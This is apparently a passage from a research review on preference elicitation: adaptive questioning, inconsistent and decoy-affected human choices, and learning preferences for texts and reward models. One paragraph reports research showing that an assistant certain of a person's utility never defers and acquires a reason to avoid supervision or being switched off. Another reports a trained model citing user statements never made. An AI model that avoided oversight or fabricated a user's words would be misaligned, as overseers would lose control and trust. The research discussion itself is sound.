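Nearly all the users in these tests were simulated, and most answered by a formula close to the one the program uses. Real people change their minds from one day to the next, and their choice between two flats can depend on which third flat is offered with them. Some of these departures from the formula only mean that the program needs more questions, but others lead it to the wrong weights however many it asks.

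### Adaptive questions in market research

Market researchers have used adaptive questions with real customers since the 1980s in conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each product feature from their reactions to whole products. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) used prototype laptop bags to test a new way of choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. The bags later went on sale, partly because of the study, and sales of their features were consistent with its predictions. This is good evidence that such answers predict purchases, but it doesn't show that adaptive questions predict them better than fixed ones.

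The 2003 method relied on people saying how strongly they preferred one product to another. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) used plain choices instead. This is the classical polyhedral method mentioned earlier. Each question cuts the region of possible weights across its longest axis, where the weights are least certain.

In simulations, the researchers compared these questions with random ones, a standard fixed design, and questions tuned beforehand to the average customer. The adaptive questions did particularly well when customers differed widely and had strong preferences, which make their answers more reliable. The researchers then used the method to help design executive education programmes, asking 354 people online to choose among four programmes at a time. They tested whether the method was practical and whether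 its options were evenly matched, but not whether the weights predicted people's later choices.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, acknowledged that the 2004 questions improved accuracy only when people made few errors. They attributed this to early mistakes. Once a wrong answer has excluded the true weights, every later question subdivides the wrong region, so adapting to the answers makes the error worse.

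Their remedy was the constant-error model. If a person picks the best of k products with probability r, this is equivalent to answering correctly a fraction a of the time and picking at random otherwise, where

a = (k × r − 1) / (k − 1)

Someone who picks the best of four products 70% of the time therefore answers genuinely 60% of the time and guesses the other 40%, with a quarter of the guesses landing on the best product by chance. For each combination of answers that might be genuine, the program finds the region of weights consistent with those answers, and it then averages over the regions. Ten questions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of questions. The predictions were not sensitive to the exact value of r, which helps because nobody knows it in advance.

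The field test involved over 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person completed two sets of questions, so the researchers could compare methods within the same person, including how well each predicted actual choices. They concluded only that the new questions "show promise relative to existing methods". This is a modest result for such a large trial, and well short of the advantages adaptive questions often have in simulation.

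Two recent trials described earlier don't settle the matter either, because the 2025 Sudoku study compared its questions with those of another adaptive method, and the 2026 heart transplant study estimated its participants' weights from adaptive questions alone.

### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants read about two fictional patients who needed a kidney and chose which one should get it. They could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, three that almost everyone would decide the same way and three meant to divide opinion. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their attributes to make the repetition harder to notice.

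The analysis included only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs. The average and spread of these rates imply that a typical participant who saw the same divisive pair twice would give the same answer about 80% of the time, in line with the 75% to 85% that Chen and Liu cite for gambles.

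Carelessness doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. The number of differing attributes doesn't explain the inconsistency alone either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five attributes, as the divisive pairs did.

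Boerstler and colleagues fitted linear weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the patients. On the divisive pairs, participants were more consistent when their own weights gave the two patients scores that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

This favours the logistic model over the constant-error model. A fixed error rate of 13% would predict far too many mistakes on the easy pairs, and a rate of 1% far too few on the hard ones. The same pattern is a problem for adaptive questioning because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, people are least consistent on close calls, which are the most informative questions about how they make trade-offs.

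People may answer inconsistently because they make random errors around stable weights or because their weights change. To look for such changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. They did the same for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
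|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People agreed with their own earlier models only about six percentage points more than with other people's. But even a simulated rule-follower that was perfectly consistent reached only 88%, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine points between people and the simulation as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. Random errors could also produce this gap, since the simulation made none. The samples were small and the participants had no stake in the outcome, so the figures may not apply to someone choosing their own home.

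### What inconsistency does to adaptive questions

It matters which explanation is right. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated both kinds of inconsistency and several other departures from the usual assumptions. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen for information gain, over up to 50 questions, and measured how well the fitted linear weights predicted 1,000 further choices.

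| How the simulated person departed from the model | Information-gain questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Random error added to the utility gap | Better, even with large errors |
| Weights redrawn before every answer | About the same, unless the variation was small |
| One complete change of weights, 5 attributes | Better again within 20 questions of the change |
| One complete change of weights, 10 attributes | The same or worse after the change |
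| If-then rules instead of weighted sums | The same or worse with few attributes, slightly better with many |
| Some attributes hidden from the program | A smaller advantage as more attributes were hidden |

The case for adaptive questions therefore holds when people make ordinary random errors, but largely disappears when their weights vary. A possible explanation is that the two kinds of error respond differently to larger differences between items. When the error is a fixed amount added to the utility gap, the program can get more reliable answers by showing items that differ more. When the weights vary, larger differences in the attributes also magnify the variation, so making a pair more extreme does not reliably make it more informative.

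If a person changes their mind partway through, the program has chosen its questions to refine an estimate that is now out of date, and it still gives the old answers full weight. One remedy is to give recent answers more weight, although this wastes information if the person's preferences were stable. Keswani and colleagues did not measure regret or test EVOI, so the effect on recommendations could be smaller than the effect on predictions.

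### Larger slates take more effort

Even with a constant γ, the logistic model predicts more mistakes on larger slates, and the program already allows for them. For example, if the best flat is better than each of the others by 1/γ, the model predicts that a person will pick it 73% of the time from a pair but only 40% of the time from a slate of five.

It does not account for γ falling as the slate grows. Comparing two flats on eight attributes takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair among five flats takes 80. A tired person may ignore some attributes or skim the last few flats. If this halved γ, the person would pick the best of the five flats 29% of the time instead of 40%.

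When items are close in utility, the information in an answer is proportional to γ², so halving γ leaves only about a quarter of the information. In the film simulations, slates of five required roughly half as many questions as pairs, but those simulations assumed the same γ for both. A modest drop in γ from pairs to slates of five would cancel that reduction. The best slate size therefore depends partly on how reliably people choose at each size, which a program could assess by estimating γ separately for each.

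### When a third item changes the choice between two others

Under the logistic model, the probability that a person picks A divided by the probability that they pick B is exp(γ × the utility gap between A and B), regardless of the other items on the slate. In real choices, the other items often change this ratio.

The best-known example is the attraction or decoy effect. Suppose a slate contains flat A, which is spacious, and flat B, which is close to work. The program then adds flat D, which is a little smaller than B and a little further from work. Nobody has a good reason to pick D, but adding it makes people more likely to pick B. In the compromise effect, an item gains support because it is between two extremes, as flat C is between A and B. In the similarity effect, a new item takes support mainly from the item it most resembles.

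A program that searches for the best shortlist should rarely include decoys, because a flat that is worse than another on every attribute adds nothing to the noiseless expected utility of selection (EUS). Compromise effects are harder to avoid, because good shortlists tend to combine opposite extremes, and the third item often falls between them. If people pick that item partly because it is in the middle, the program will overestimate how much they like balanced flats. Pairwise questions avoid all three effects, but more of them are needed.

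### Inferring utilities from imperfect perception

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (NeurIPS 2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues try to infer utilities while allowing for such effects. Their model, CRCS, builds on an earlier theory that people choose as well as they can with imperfect perceptions. In this model, a person has only a rough impression of each item's utility and an imperfect sense of which item is better on each attribute. They then pick the item with the highest expected utility given both.

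This can produce a decoy effect without any change in what the person wants. If someone is unsure how good B is, noticing that it is better than D in every way is a reason to think more highly of B, and no option on the slate gives them a similar reason to think more highly of A. For normally distributed utilities, learning that an item is better than another random item raises its expected utility by 0.56 standard deviations.

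The difficulty is computational, because no simple formula gives the expected utilities, and the person's impressions are hidden from the program. De Peuter and colleagues therefore train two neural networks on simulated choices:

1. They draw random slates, utility weights and levels of perceptual error, and simulate the person's impressions.
2. The first network learns to predict each item's true utility from those impressions.
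3. The second network learns how often a simulated person picks each item, given only the slate, the weights and the error levels.
4. For real choices, the program searches for the weights and error levels that make the second network's predictions fit best.

A variant, LC-CRCS, lets the utility weights shift with the attributes of the items on the slate, a mechanism it borrows from the existing LCL model.

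The researchers tested the models on four sets of human choices. In Hotels, participants chose among three hotels described by price and average rating, with the options designed to cause attraction, compromise and similarity effects. District-Smart contains judgments about which of two voting districts is more compact, based on six geometric measures. In Car-Alt, people chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 features each. In the Dumbalska data, people ranked three rental properties by value for money, and the researchers treated the top-ranked property as the choice.

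The scores below measure how improbable each model considered choices that the researchers had held back from fitting, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Logistic | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| District-Smart | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Car-Alt | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Dumbalska | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS had the best score on three datasets (tied with CRCS on Hotels), improving on the logistic model by 4% to 6%. The Dumbalska result is the most relevant to elicitation because it is the only one based on fitting each person separately. The other models describe whole populations, and a single logistic model can fit a population badly just because tastes differ, even if each person follows a logistic model exactly.

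On Car-Alt, LCL did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few examples of cars to train the first network properly. This is a concern for scaling, because Car-Alt had the largest slates and by far the most attributes. The networks have to be trained on slates like those they will be used on, and the variety of possible slates grows quickly with slate size and the number of attributes.

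The inferred utilities improved much more than the predictions. For six sets of voting districts, small groups of participants had also ranked the districts directly. Rankings from the logistic model's utilities put 58% of pairs in the same order as these participants did, compared with 64% for LCL, 76% for LC-CRCS and 81% for CRCS. LCL still predicted individual choices better than CRCS, so a program that selects its response model by predictive accuracy alone could end up with the wrong utilities.

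Two details complicate this result. The district choices were all between pairs, so a third item cannot have caused the logistic model's errors, and CRCS's improvement must come from other parts of the model. The researchers also had to constrain the extra parameters of LCL, CRCS and LC-CRCS to get utilities that matched the rankings. For the CRCS models, they used prior knowledge of how the model works, which may account for some of the advantage.

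### How a program becomes sure of the wrong weights

A small example shows what happens when a program ignores a decoy effect. A tenant puts a weight of 0.55 on space and 0.45 on closeness. Flat A is worth 2.1 to this tenant and flat B 1.9, so with γ = 2 they pick A over B 60% of the time. The program considers only these weights and the reverse, 0.45 on space and 0.55 on closeness, and starts by giving each pair a probability of 0.5. Each pick of A multiplies the odds of the true weights by e^0.4, or 1.49, and each pick of B divides them by the same number.

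Now suppose every slate also includes a decoy that is worse than B in every way. The decoy is so poor that the tenant never picks it and the program gives it almost no chance of being picked, but its presence lowers the tenant's rate of picking A to 45%. The table shows typical results, assuming that the questions involve different flats with the same attribute gaps.

| Answers | Picks of A, no decoy | Probability of true weights | Picks of A, with decoy | Probability of true weights |
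|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.83 | 9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.9997 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 120 | over 0.9999 | 90 | 0.0003 |

More answers make the program more certain of the wrong weights. Allowing every possible weight would not help, because the belief would settle on a weight of 0.475 for space, where the logistic model predicts a 45% chance of choosing A. Placing decoys beside A as often as beside B might roughly cancel the bias, but a program that chooses its own slates is not guaranteed to do this unless its designers build it in.

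A wrong value of γ is less serious in this kind of example, because more answers correct the mistake. Suppose a space-first tenant from the first example has a γ of 0.5, but the program uses 2. The tenant picks A over B 62% of the time. After five answers, there is a 28% chance that most of them favour B, in which case the program is overconfident and gives the wrong type a probability of at least 88%. After 51 answers, the chance that most of them favour B is about 4%.

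Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what comparisons can reveal in general. For pairs, the logistic model implies a rule about odds:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If a person picks A over B four times out of five, and B over C equally often, the model requires them to pick A over C 16 times out of 17. When real choices break this rule, no set of utilities can reproduce them all. Fitting the model then leads to the closest approximation, which minimises

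average over the compared pairs of D(true choice probability, predicted choice probability)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As answers accumulate, a Bayesian posterior with the same response model, and therefore the same likelihood, generally concentrates on the same approximation.

The average covers only the pairs the program asks about, and pairs it asks about often count for more. When the model is wrong, two programs that ask the same person different questions can therefore arrive at different weights, each with high confidence. If the model is right and the questions cover all the attributes, the choice of questions affects only how quickly the program learns.

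Pukdee and colleagues checked this with artificial data on 16 items. They generated one set of comparisons that followed the logistic model and another that did not, designed so that the same utilities fit both best. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the first set and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. By then the estimated utilities were close to the best-fitting ones for both sets, and slightly closer for the second, so most of the second set's remaining error came from the logistic model rather than from too little data.

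Wrong weights don't always lead to a bad recommendation. In the decoy example, the compromise flat C is worth 2.2 under either set of weights, so a program that can recommend it has zero regret. If only A and B are available, recommending B gives a regret of 0.2. A biased response model harms recommendations most when the bias affects a trade-off that separates the best items.

### Options that a person cannot rank

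A more basic objection is that a person may have no complete ranking for the program to discover. Someone might judge a large flat in the suburbs to be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a small one near work. Taking £5 off one rent would settle a near-tie, but it might not settle this choice if the person cannot say how extra space compares with a shorter commute.

Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with two utility functions. One option is clearly better only if it is better on both. If the person has to choose anyway, they weight the two functions on the spot, and the weight varies from one occasion to the next. The program sees something that looks like random error:

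P(x over y) ≈ Φ( average gap / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much better x is than y on each utility function. The average gap combines them using the person's average weight, and τ is roughly the standard deviation of the weight. Φ is the normal probability used earlier. The errors are largest when one function favors x and the other favors y.

For example, the two functions could be space and closeness, with an average weight of 0.55 on space and τ = 0.1. If flat A scores 2 more than flat B on space and 2 less on closeness, the average gap is 0.2 and the person picks A 69% of the time. A flat that scores 0.2 more than B on both has the same average gap, but the person picks it over B every time. The logistic model predicts the same choice probability in both cases. Keswani and colleagues found little benefit from adaptive questions under this kind of inconsistency, where the weights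 are redrawn before each answer.

Benavoli and colleagues study how forcing people to choose between incomparable options affects an AI assistant that learns from their answers. In their analysis, the assistant can carry out a new action, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who may then approve the action or switch the assistant off. An assistant that is certain of the person's utility function never defers to someone who makes mistakes, because deferring seems to offer only the risk of a wrong choice. Forced choices between incomparable options make a fully rational person look error-prone, which gives such an assistant a reason to avoid supervision.

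The researchers also simulated 1,000 cases in which an ordinary, error-prone person made 30 noisy comparisons. The assistant that used a single estimate never deferred, while assistants that tracked uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. For incomparable options, the researchers propose letting people answer that they cannot compare them, and learning several utility functions instead of one. They call current alignment methods flawed from the start because annotators usually have to choose one option as better.

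The argument is strongest against systems that don't measure uncertainty. A Bayesian program can still have reason to defer after forced choices, so the more immediate risk for Bayesian elicitation is that it learns a false average of two incompatible views. Learning several utility functions also has drawbacks. With linear utility, two functions have twice as many unknown weights as one. There may also be no single best item, only a set of items that no other item beats on every function. In a large catalogue, that set can be far too long to show anyone, and in the packing problems described earlier, it contained several million bags.

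Some interviews already allow a version of this answer, such as "too close to call" in the heart transplant study. The program treated this as a near-tie, although some people may have meant that they could not compare the two outcomes. Asking again with one option slightly improved could help separate the two meanings, but it would make the interview longer.

### Preferences that form during the interview

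Someone who has never looked for a flat may not know what a shorter commute is worth to them until they see a few trade-offs. Research in psychology and behavioural economics suggests that people often form their preferences as they choose, especially in unfamiliar situations. Their early answers may then reflect a different utility function from the one they have at the end of the interview.

Viappiani and Boutilier accept this and say that helping people form their preferences is an important part of a recommender's job. But they argue that a program still has to find out what those preferences are, whether they are long-held or newly formed. This argument is convincing when people settle on much the same preferences whatever they see first. Early questions then serve as practice, and the program can give the answers less weight or repeat a few of the questions later to check.

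The reply is weaker if the questions help shape people's final preferences. A tenant who first compares flats by commuting time might come to care more about commuting than if the first questions had been about space. Either set of weights would be genuine, and either recommendation could have zero regret by the tenant's own final standard, so researchers could not use regret to tell which interview had served the tenant better. To test whether questions have this effect, they could randomly assign people to one of two sets of opening questions, give everyone the same final choices, and check whether the two groups still differ some weeks later.

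## Experiments in which the options are texts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. The packing problems also had too many options to list, but every bag came with five known attributes, and a solver could find the best bag for any weights on those attributes. Texts come with no attributes, and no solver can find the best answer to a question or the best news article.

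A program can get attributes for texts by naming a few in words, such as "discusses science", or by using an embedding, which often has hundreds of numbers. This choice determines how many weights the program has to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues proved a lower bound whose main term, with ε = 0.05, is about 25 comparisons for ten attributes and about 2,100 for a 768-number embedding.

Researchers have applied elicitation to texts for two purposes. One is to learn what a single person wants to read or how they want an AI assistant to answer. The other is to train a reward model, usually from many people's judgments. A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs.

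### A language model that names the features

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task, such as recommending news, and lists ten features that an article might have.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a wider spread for features that rank higher.
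3. The Bayesian program considers questions in which each option has two of the ten features, and picks the one with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and writes an example article for each option.
5. The program reweights its particles with the logistic response model, fits a bell curve to them and draws new particles from it.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores both on the ten features, and the program applies the learned weights.

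There are 45 ways to pick two features out of ten, and comparing these pairs two at a time gives 990 possible questions. The program can check all of them, and adding a million articles would not increase the number of questions.

In the user study, 39 to 48 people recruited online tested each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between New York Times articles in 15 pairs, seeing only the headline and opening lines of each. The score was the improvement in predictive accuracy accumulated over the interview, so versions that learned quickly scored higher.

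The full OPEN system scored highest. The score fell when GPT-4 predicted people's choices from the same answers, which suggests keeping explicit weights helped. It also fell when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, and when participants had to interpret bare lists of features. GPT-4 predicted choices better after asking open-ended questions than after asking for comparisons, but still less well than OPEN did. Participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did.

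Each group had only about 40 people, with 15 test pairs per person, so chance alone would typically shift a group's accuracy by about two percentage points. The study had no version that chose comparisons at random, so it cannot show how much choosing them by information gain contributed. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a current model might do better without the Bayesian program.

### Starting from what other people want

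OPEN's prior came from GPT-4's predictions of which features matter. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, instead learn the prior from other users' complete preference profiles. Their system, CAPE, finds out how someone wants an AI assistant to answer, such as how much detail or humour to include. It uses correlations between preferences in those profiles to predict preferences the person has not been asked about.

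In CAPE, users rate one criterion at a time instead of choosing between texts. The next question might be about humour if a user gives conversational tone 5 out of 5, or about formal definitions if they give it 1.

The tests used problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and commonsense reasoning. CAPE tracked 15 criteria per problem, although a typical user cared about only two to four. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to fit the predicted preferences, and a language model judged how well the answer suited the user. On the scale below, an answer written with no knowledge of the user scores 0, and one written with the user's true profile scores 100.

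| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier users' preferences | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE, with about 12,000 parameters, averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for the trained language model, which has 8 billion. But a baseline that assumes everyone has average preferences gets 75.5 without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions closed only about a fifth of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

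Most of that improvement came from the correlations rather than from the choice of questions. Without the correlations, asking questions improved only slowly on the population average. With them, six questions about random criteria did as well as five chosen questions. All the users were simulated, and a language model gave their answers.

### Learning from free text

A sentence can reveal more than a choice between two options, but no standard formula gives the probability that a person with particular utility weights would write it. GUIDE, the investment adviser described earlier, uses a language model to rate how strongly a statement bears on each preference dimension, and in which direction. For example, "I love volatility" counts as evidence of a high tolerance for risk. The program converts these ratings into a limited change in the weight of each particle, so free text and pairwise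 choices update the same belief. The size of the change is a design decision and isn't based on a measured error rate, so the program may end up too confident or too cautious.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a person's comments and compare many pairs of outcomes on the person's behalf. A Gaussian process then learns from these comparisons. A remark that cost matters more than speed could settle dozens of pairs, which saves the person a lot of effort. But if the language model misinterprets the remark, it may get all those pairs wrong, and a standard update would treat them as dozens of independent pieces of evidence. LILO did better than conventional preference-based methods in tests with predefined utility functions, especially when feedback was scarce.

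Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on 75 investment portfolios. A language model played five kinds of investor, each with a hidden linear utility function, in 50 simulations per investor. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one turn, compared with 0.678 for OPEN, and GUIDE's fell to 0.038 after five turns.

A version of GUIDE limited to pairwise questions started at 0.279, so the varied question types do not explain this early lead. The lead more likely comes from how GUIDE decides what to ask about. It takes its first preference dimensions and priors from a survey of investors, then looks for missing dimensions during the conversation. Without this search, the pairwise version learned more slowly for all five investors. For the one interested in sustainability, the share of the initial regret removed per turn fell from 24% to 1%. The survey-based priors on their own made little difference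 to this rate.

The comparison with OPEN was not entirely fair, because GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OPEN ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the language models.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

OPEN and CAPE keep asking until the time or the questions run out. REVOIR, the program in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), asks its best question only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of reading and answering it. Its particles are sentences describing what the person might want. A language model proposes several of them and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates the answers, and estimates how much each question would improve the program's next action.

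One test used cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of earlier users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A language model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR's score fell to 49.5%, so they accounted for about half of its lead.

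Another test, on ambiguous factual questions, compared value of information with methods that try to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4 mini, those methods were nearly as accurate but asked users 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The theory predicts this, because some uncertainty about what a person means does not affect the best answer. Language models played the users in both tests.

REVOIR scores a question only by its benefit to the current task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* that an assistant can reuse the answer. Suppose the effort of asking about someone's preferred seat is scored at 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each later flight booking by 0.05. The benefit to one booking is too small to justify the question, but the total over four bookings is 0.20, which exceeds the effort. Their program, APA, estimates how often each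 preference will matter in future tasks and adds up the benefits before subtracting the effort of asking.

The researchers tested APA on synthetic users with 27 listed attributes. A fixed rule produced each user's answers from a stored profile. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the missing preferences worth asking for were worth it only because the answers would be used repeatedly. A program that considered only the current task asked for 5.1% of these preferences, while APA asked for 80.3%.

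Over ten tasks, APA's overall average net utility was 6.755, compared with 6.664 for the program that considered only the current task, a small gain that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among users who had such preferences, the gain over 20 tasks was larger (0.263) and significant. APA also seems to ask too many questions, since an ideal planner given the answers and the future tasks asked about only 45% of these preferences. Having a small language model rank the unknown facts by importance gave worse results than asking no questions.

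### What a simulated user can show

When language models play the users, researchers know the true preferences, as in the earlier simulations, but can also test whether a program recovers them from conversation. These tests can also expose faults, such as a program asking everyone the same questions regardless of their answers.

They cannot show how common particular preferences are or which ones go together in real people. This matters most for CAPE, whose advantage depends on correlations between preferences. If its simulated users are more stereotyped than real people, both CAPE and the population average will look more accurate than they are.

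Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in REVOIR about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with REVOIR's automatic scoring of answers in 41 of 57. This is reasonable evidence that individual replies are plausible, but not that a population of simulated users resembles a real one.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more cooperative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to refer to earlier statements the user had never made, and the simulated user accepted them, though a real person would probably have objected.

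When one language model lists the important features and a similar model plays the user, the list may suit that simulated user better than it would suit a person. GUIDE's investors had linear utility over the portfolios' recorded features, so the test could not show what happens when a person cares about something the data leaves out.

### Uncertainty in a reward model

Developers usually use the logistic response model to train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score acts as a utility, and the reward model's parameters act as the weights.

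Computing a posterior over all of a network's parameters is impractical. The Laplace approximation needs a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, which means about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries even for a network with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the approximation only to the last layer. The earlier layers turn each text into about 512 numbers, and the last layer calculates a weighted sum of them, so the utility function is linear in these learned attributes. The table shrinks to about 260,000 entries.

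To choose a comparison, the program generates several answers to a prompt. It draws one set of last-layer weights from the posterior and picks the answer that scores highest under those weights. It then picks a second answer based on both how strong that answer is and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is.

The experiment used an existing reward model's judgments instead of people's. After 1,400 comparisons, the new reward model correctly predicted 56.1% of unseen preferences when the pairs were random, and 57.7% to 59.7% when the program selected them, depending on how the program mixed the criteria. After 3,500 comparisons, it correctly predicted 54.9% with random pairs and 58.7% to 63.5% with selected pairs.

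Selected pairs did better in every version, but all the results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger experiment was a single run, and random selection did slightly worse there than in the smaller one despite having 2.5 times as much data, so chance may account for much of the difference between selected and random pairs. Training changed about six million parameters, but the program represented uncertainty about only the last 512 or so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

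### How many comparisons selection saves

The most favourable result comes from a method that chooses all its questions in advance. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, consider a collection of prompts, each with several answers for a person to rank. Their method, Dope, decides what share π(i) of the questions should be about each prompt i, so as to maximise

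log det( Σ π(i) Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ ), summing over the prompts

Aᵢ contains the attribute differences between the answers to prompt i. The determinant is large when the questions test every combination of attributes, and zero if they leave some combination untested. If only one prompt in 2,000 gives information about some attribute, random selection would need 2,000 questions on average to reach that prompt, while Dope includes it from the start. The best plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different prompts, or 666 for 36 attributes, however many are available.

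The researchers tested Dope on 2,000 prompts from each of two public datasets of language-model answers. On one, Dope needed 300 rankings to match the accuracy that random selection and the other closest methods reached after 1,000. On the other, it needed 150 to match what the next-best method achieved after 500.

These savings depend heavily on how the researchers represented the texts. They compressed each 768-number embedding to six or ten numbers, then multiplied every prompt number by every answer number to get 36 or 100 attributes. Without compression, this would have produced 589,824 attributes. A linear model using the same compressed attributes generated the simulated rankings, so the compression could not discard anything that affected those rankings.

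*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for active selection in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges took the place of people. Compared with random selection, active selection brought little or no improvement in how often the judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did protect one small model from occasional severe losses of general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers already vary enough for random pairs to be informative.

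However, the study tested only one selection rule, which chooses prompts on which the model is uncertain and then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. Under the logistic model, the outcomes of those pairs are the easiest to predict, so a judge's answer should add little information. The result is therefore strong evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against choosing by information gain or EVOI.

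Experiments with human judgments have not shown a clearer benefit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowd workers' comparisons of behaviour in simulated control tasks, and none did better with selected comparisons than with random ones. The paper's main algorithm assumes a single judge, but these comparisons came from many.

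### When each answer comes from a different person

If a reward model fits one utility function to choices pooled from many people, it treats their disagreements as random error. When half of them want short answers and half want long ones, more comparisons give a more precise estimate of an average, which may suit nobody, rather than of any one person's utility function.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what a program can learn when each person answers only one or two questions. They assume that utility is linear in the embedding and that each person's weight vector has length 1, so nobody's preferences count for more than anyone else's. They also assume that the program can find two texts whose embeddings differ in any given direction.

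One comparison per person is enough to find the text with the highest average utility. Suppose the program asks each person to choose between two texts whose embeddings differ in a random direction. It then subtracts the rejected text's embedding from the chosen text's, scales the difference to length 1, and averages the results over everyone. Differences unrelated to people's weights cancel out, so the average points in the direction of the average weights.

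This takes little data from each person but requires many people. With this simple method, estimating the average weights to within ε takes roughly 1.6 × d/ε² people, or about 80,000 for d = 512 dimensions and ε = 0.1.

If each person answers only one question, the program can't learn how much people disagree. For example, half of one population might want formal answers and half informal ones, while nobody cares about humour. In another, half might want humour and half none, while nobody cares about formality. If people choose at random when they don't care, every question splits both populations evenly, so the program can't tell them apart.

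Two answers per person can distinguish the two populations. If the program asks everyone two questions about formality, people in the first population give matching answers, while people in the second do so only half the time. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. One comparison per person is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong.

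A program also needs that distribution as its prior when it interviews a new person. CAPE learned its prior from complete profiles, which take a lot of work to collect. In principle, a company could instead learn one from a very large number of users who each gave two answers, if it recorded which answers came from the same person.

### Solved or moved?

Each system works with a short description of the texts, so the number of possible texts no longer determines how much computation it takes to choose a question. The table shows where each system's description came from.

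| System | Attributes tracked | Source of the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 10 | A language model |
| CAPE | 15 per task | A benchmark's list of criteria |
| APA | 27 | The researchers |
| Dope | 36 or 100 | Compressed embeddings |
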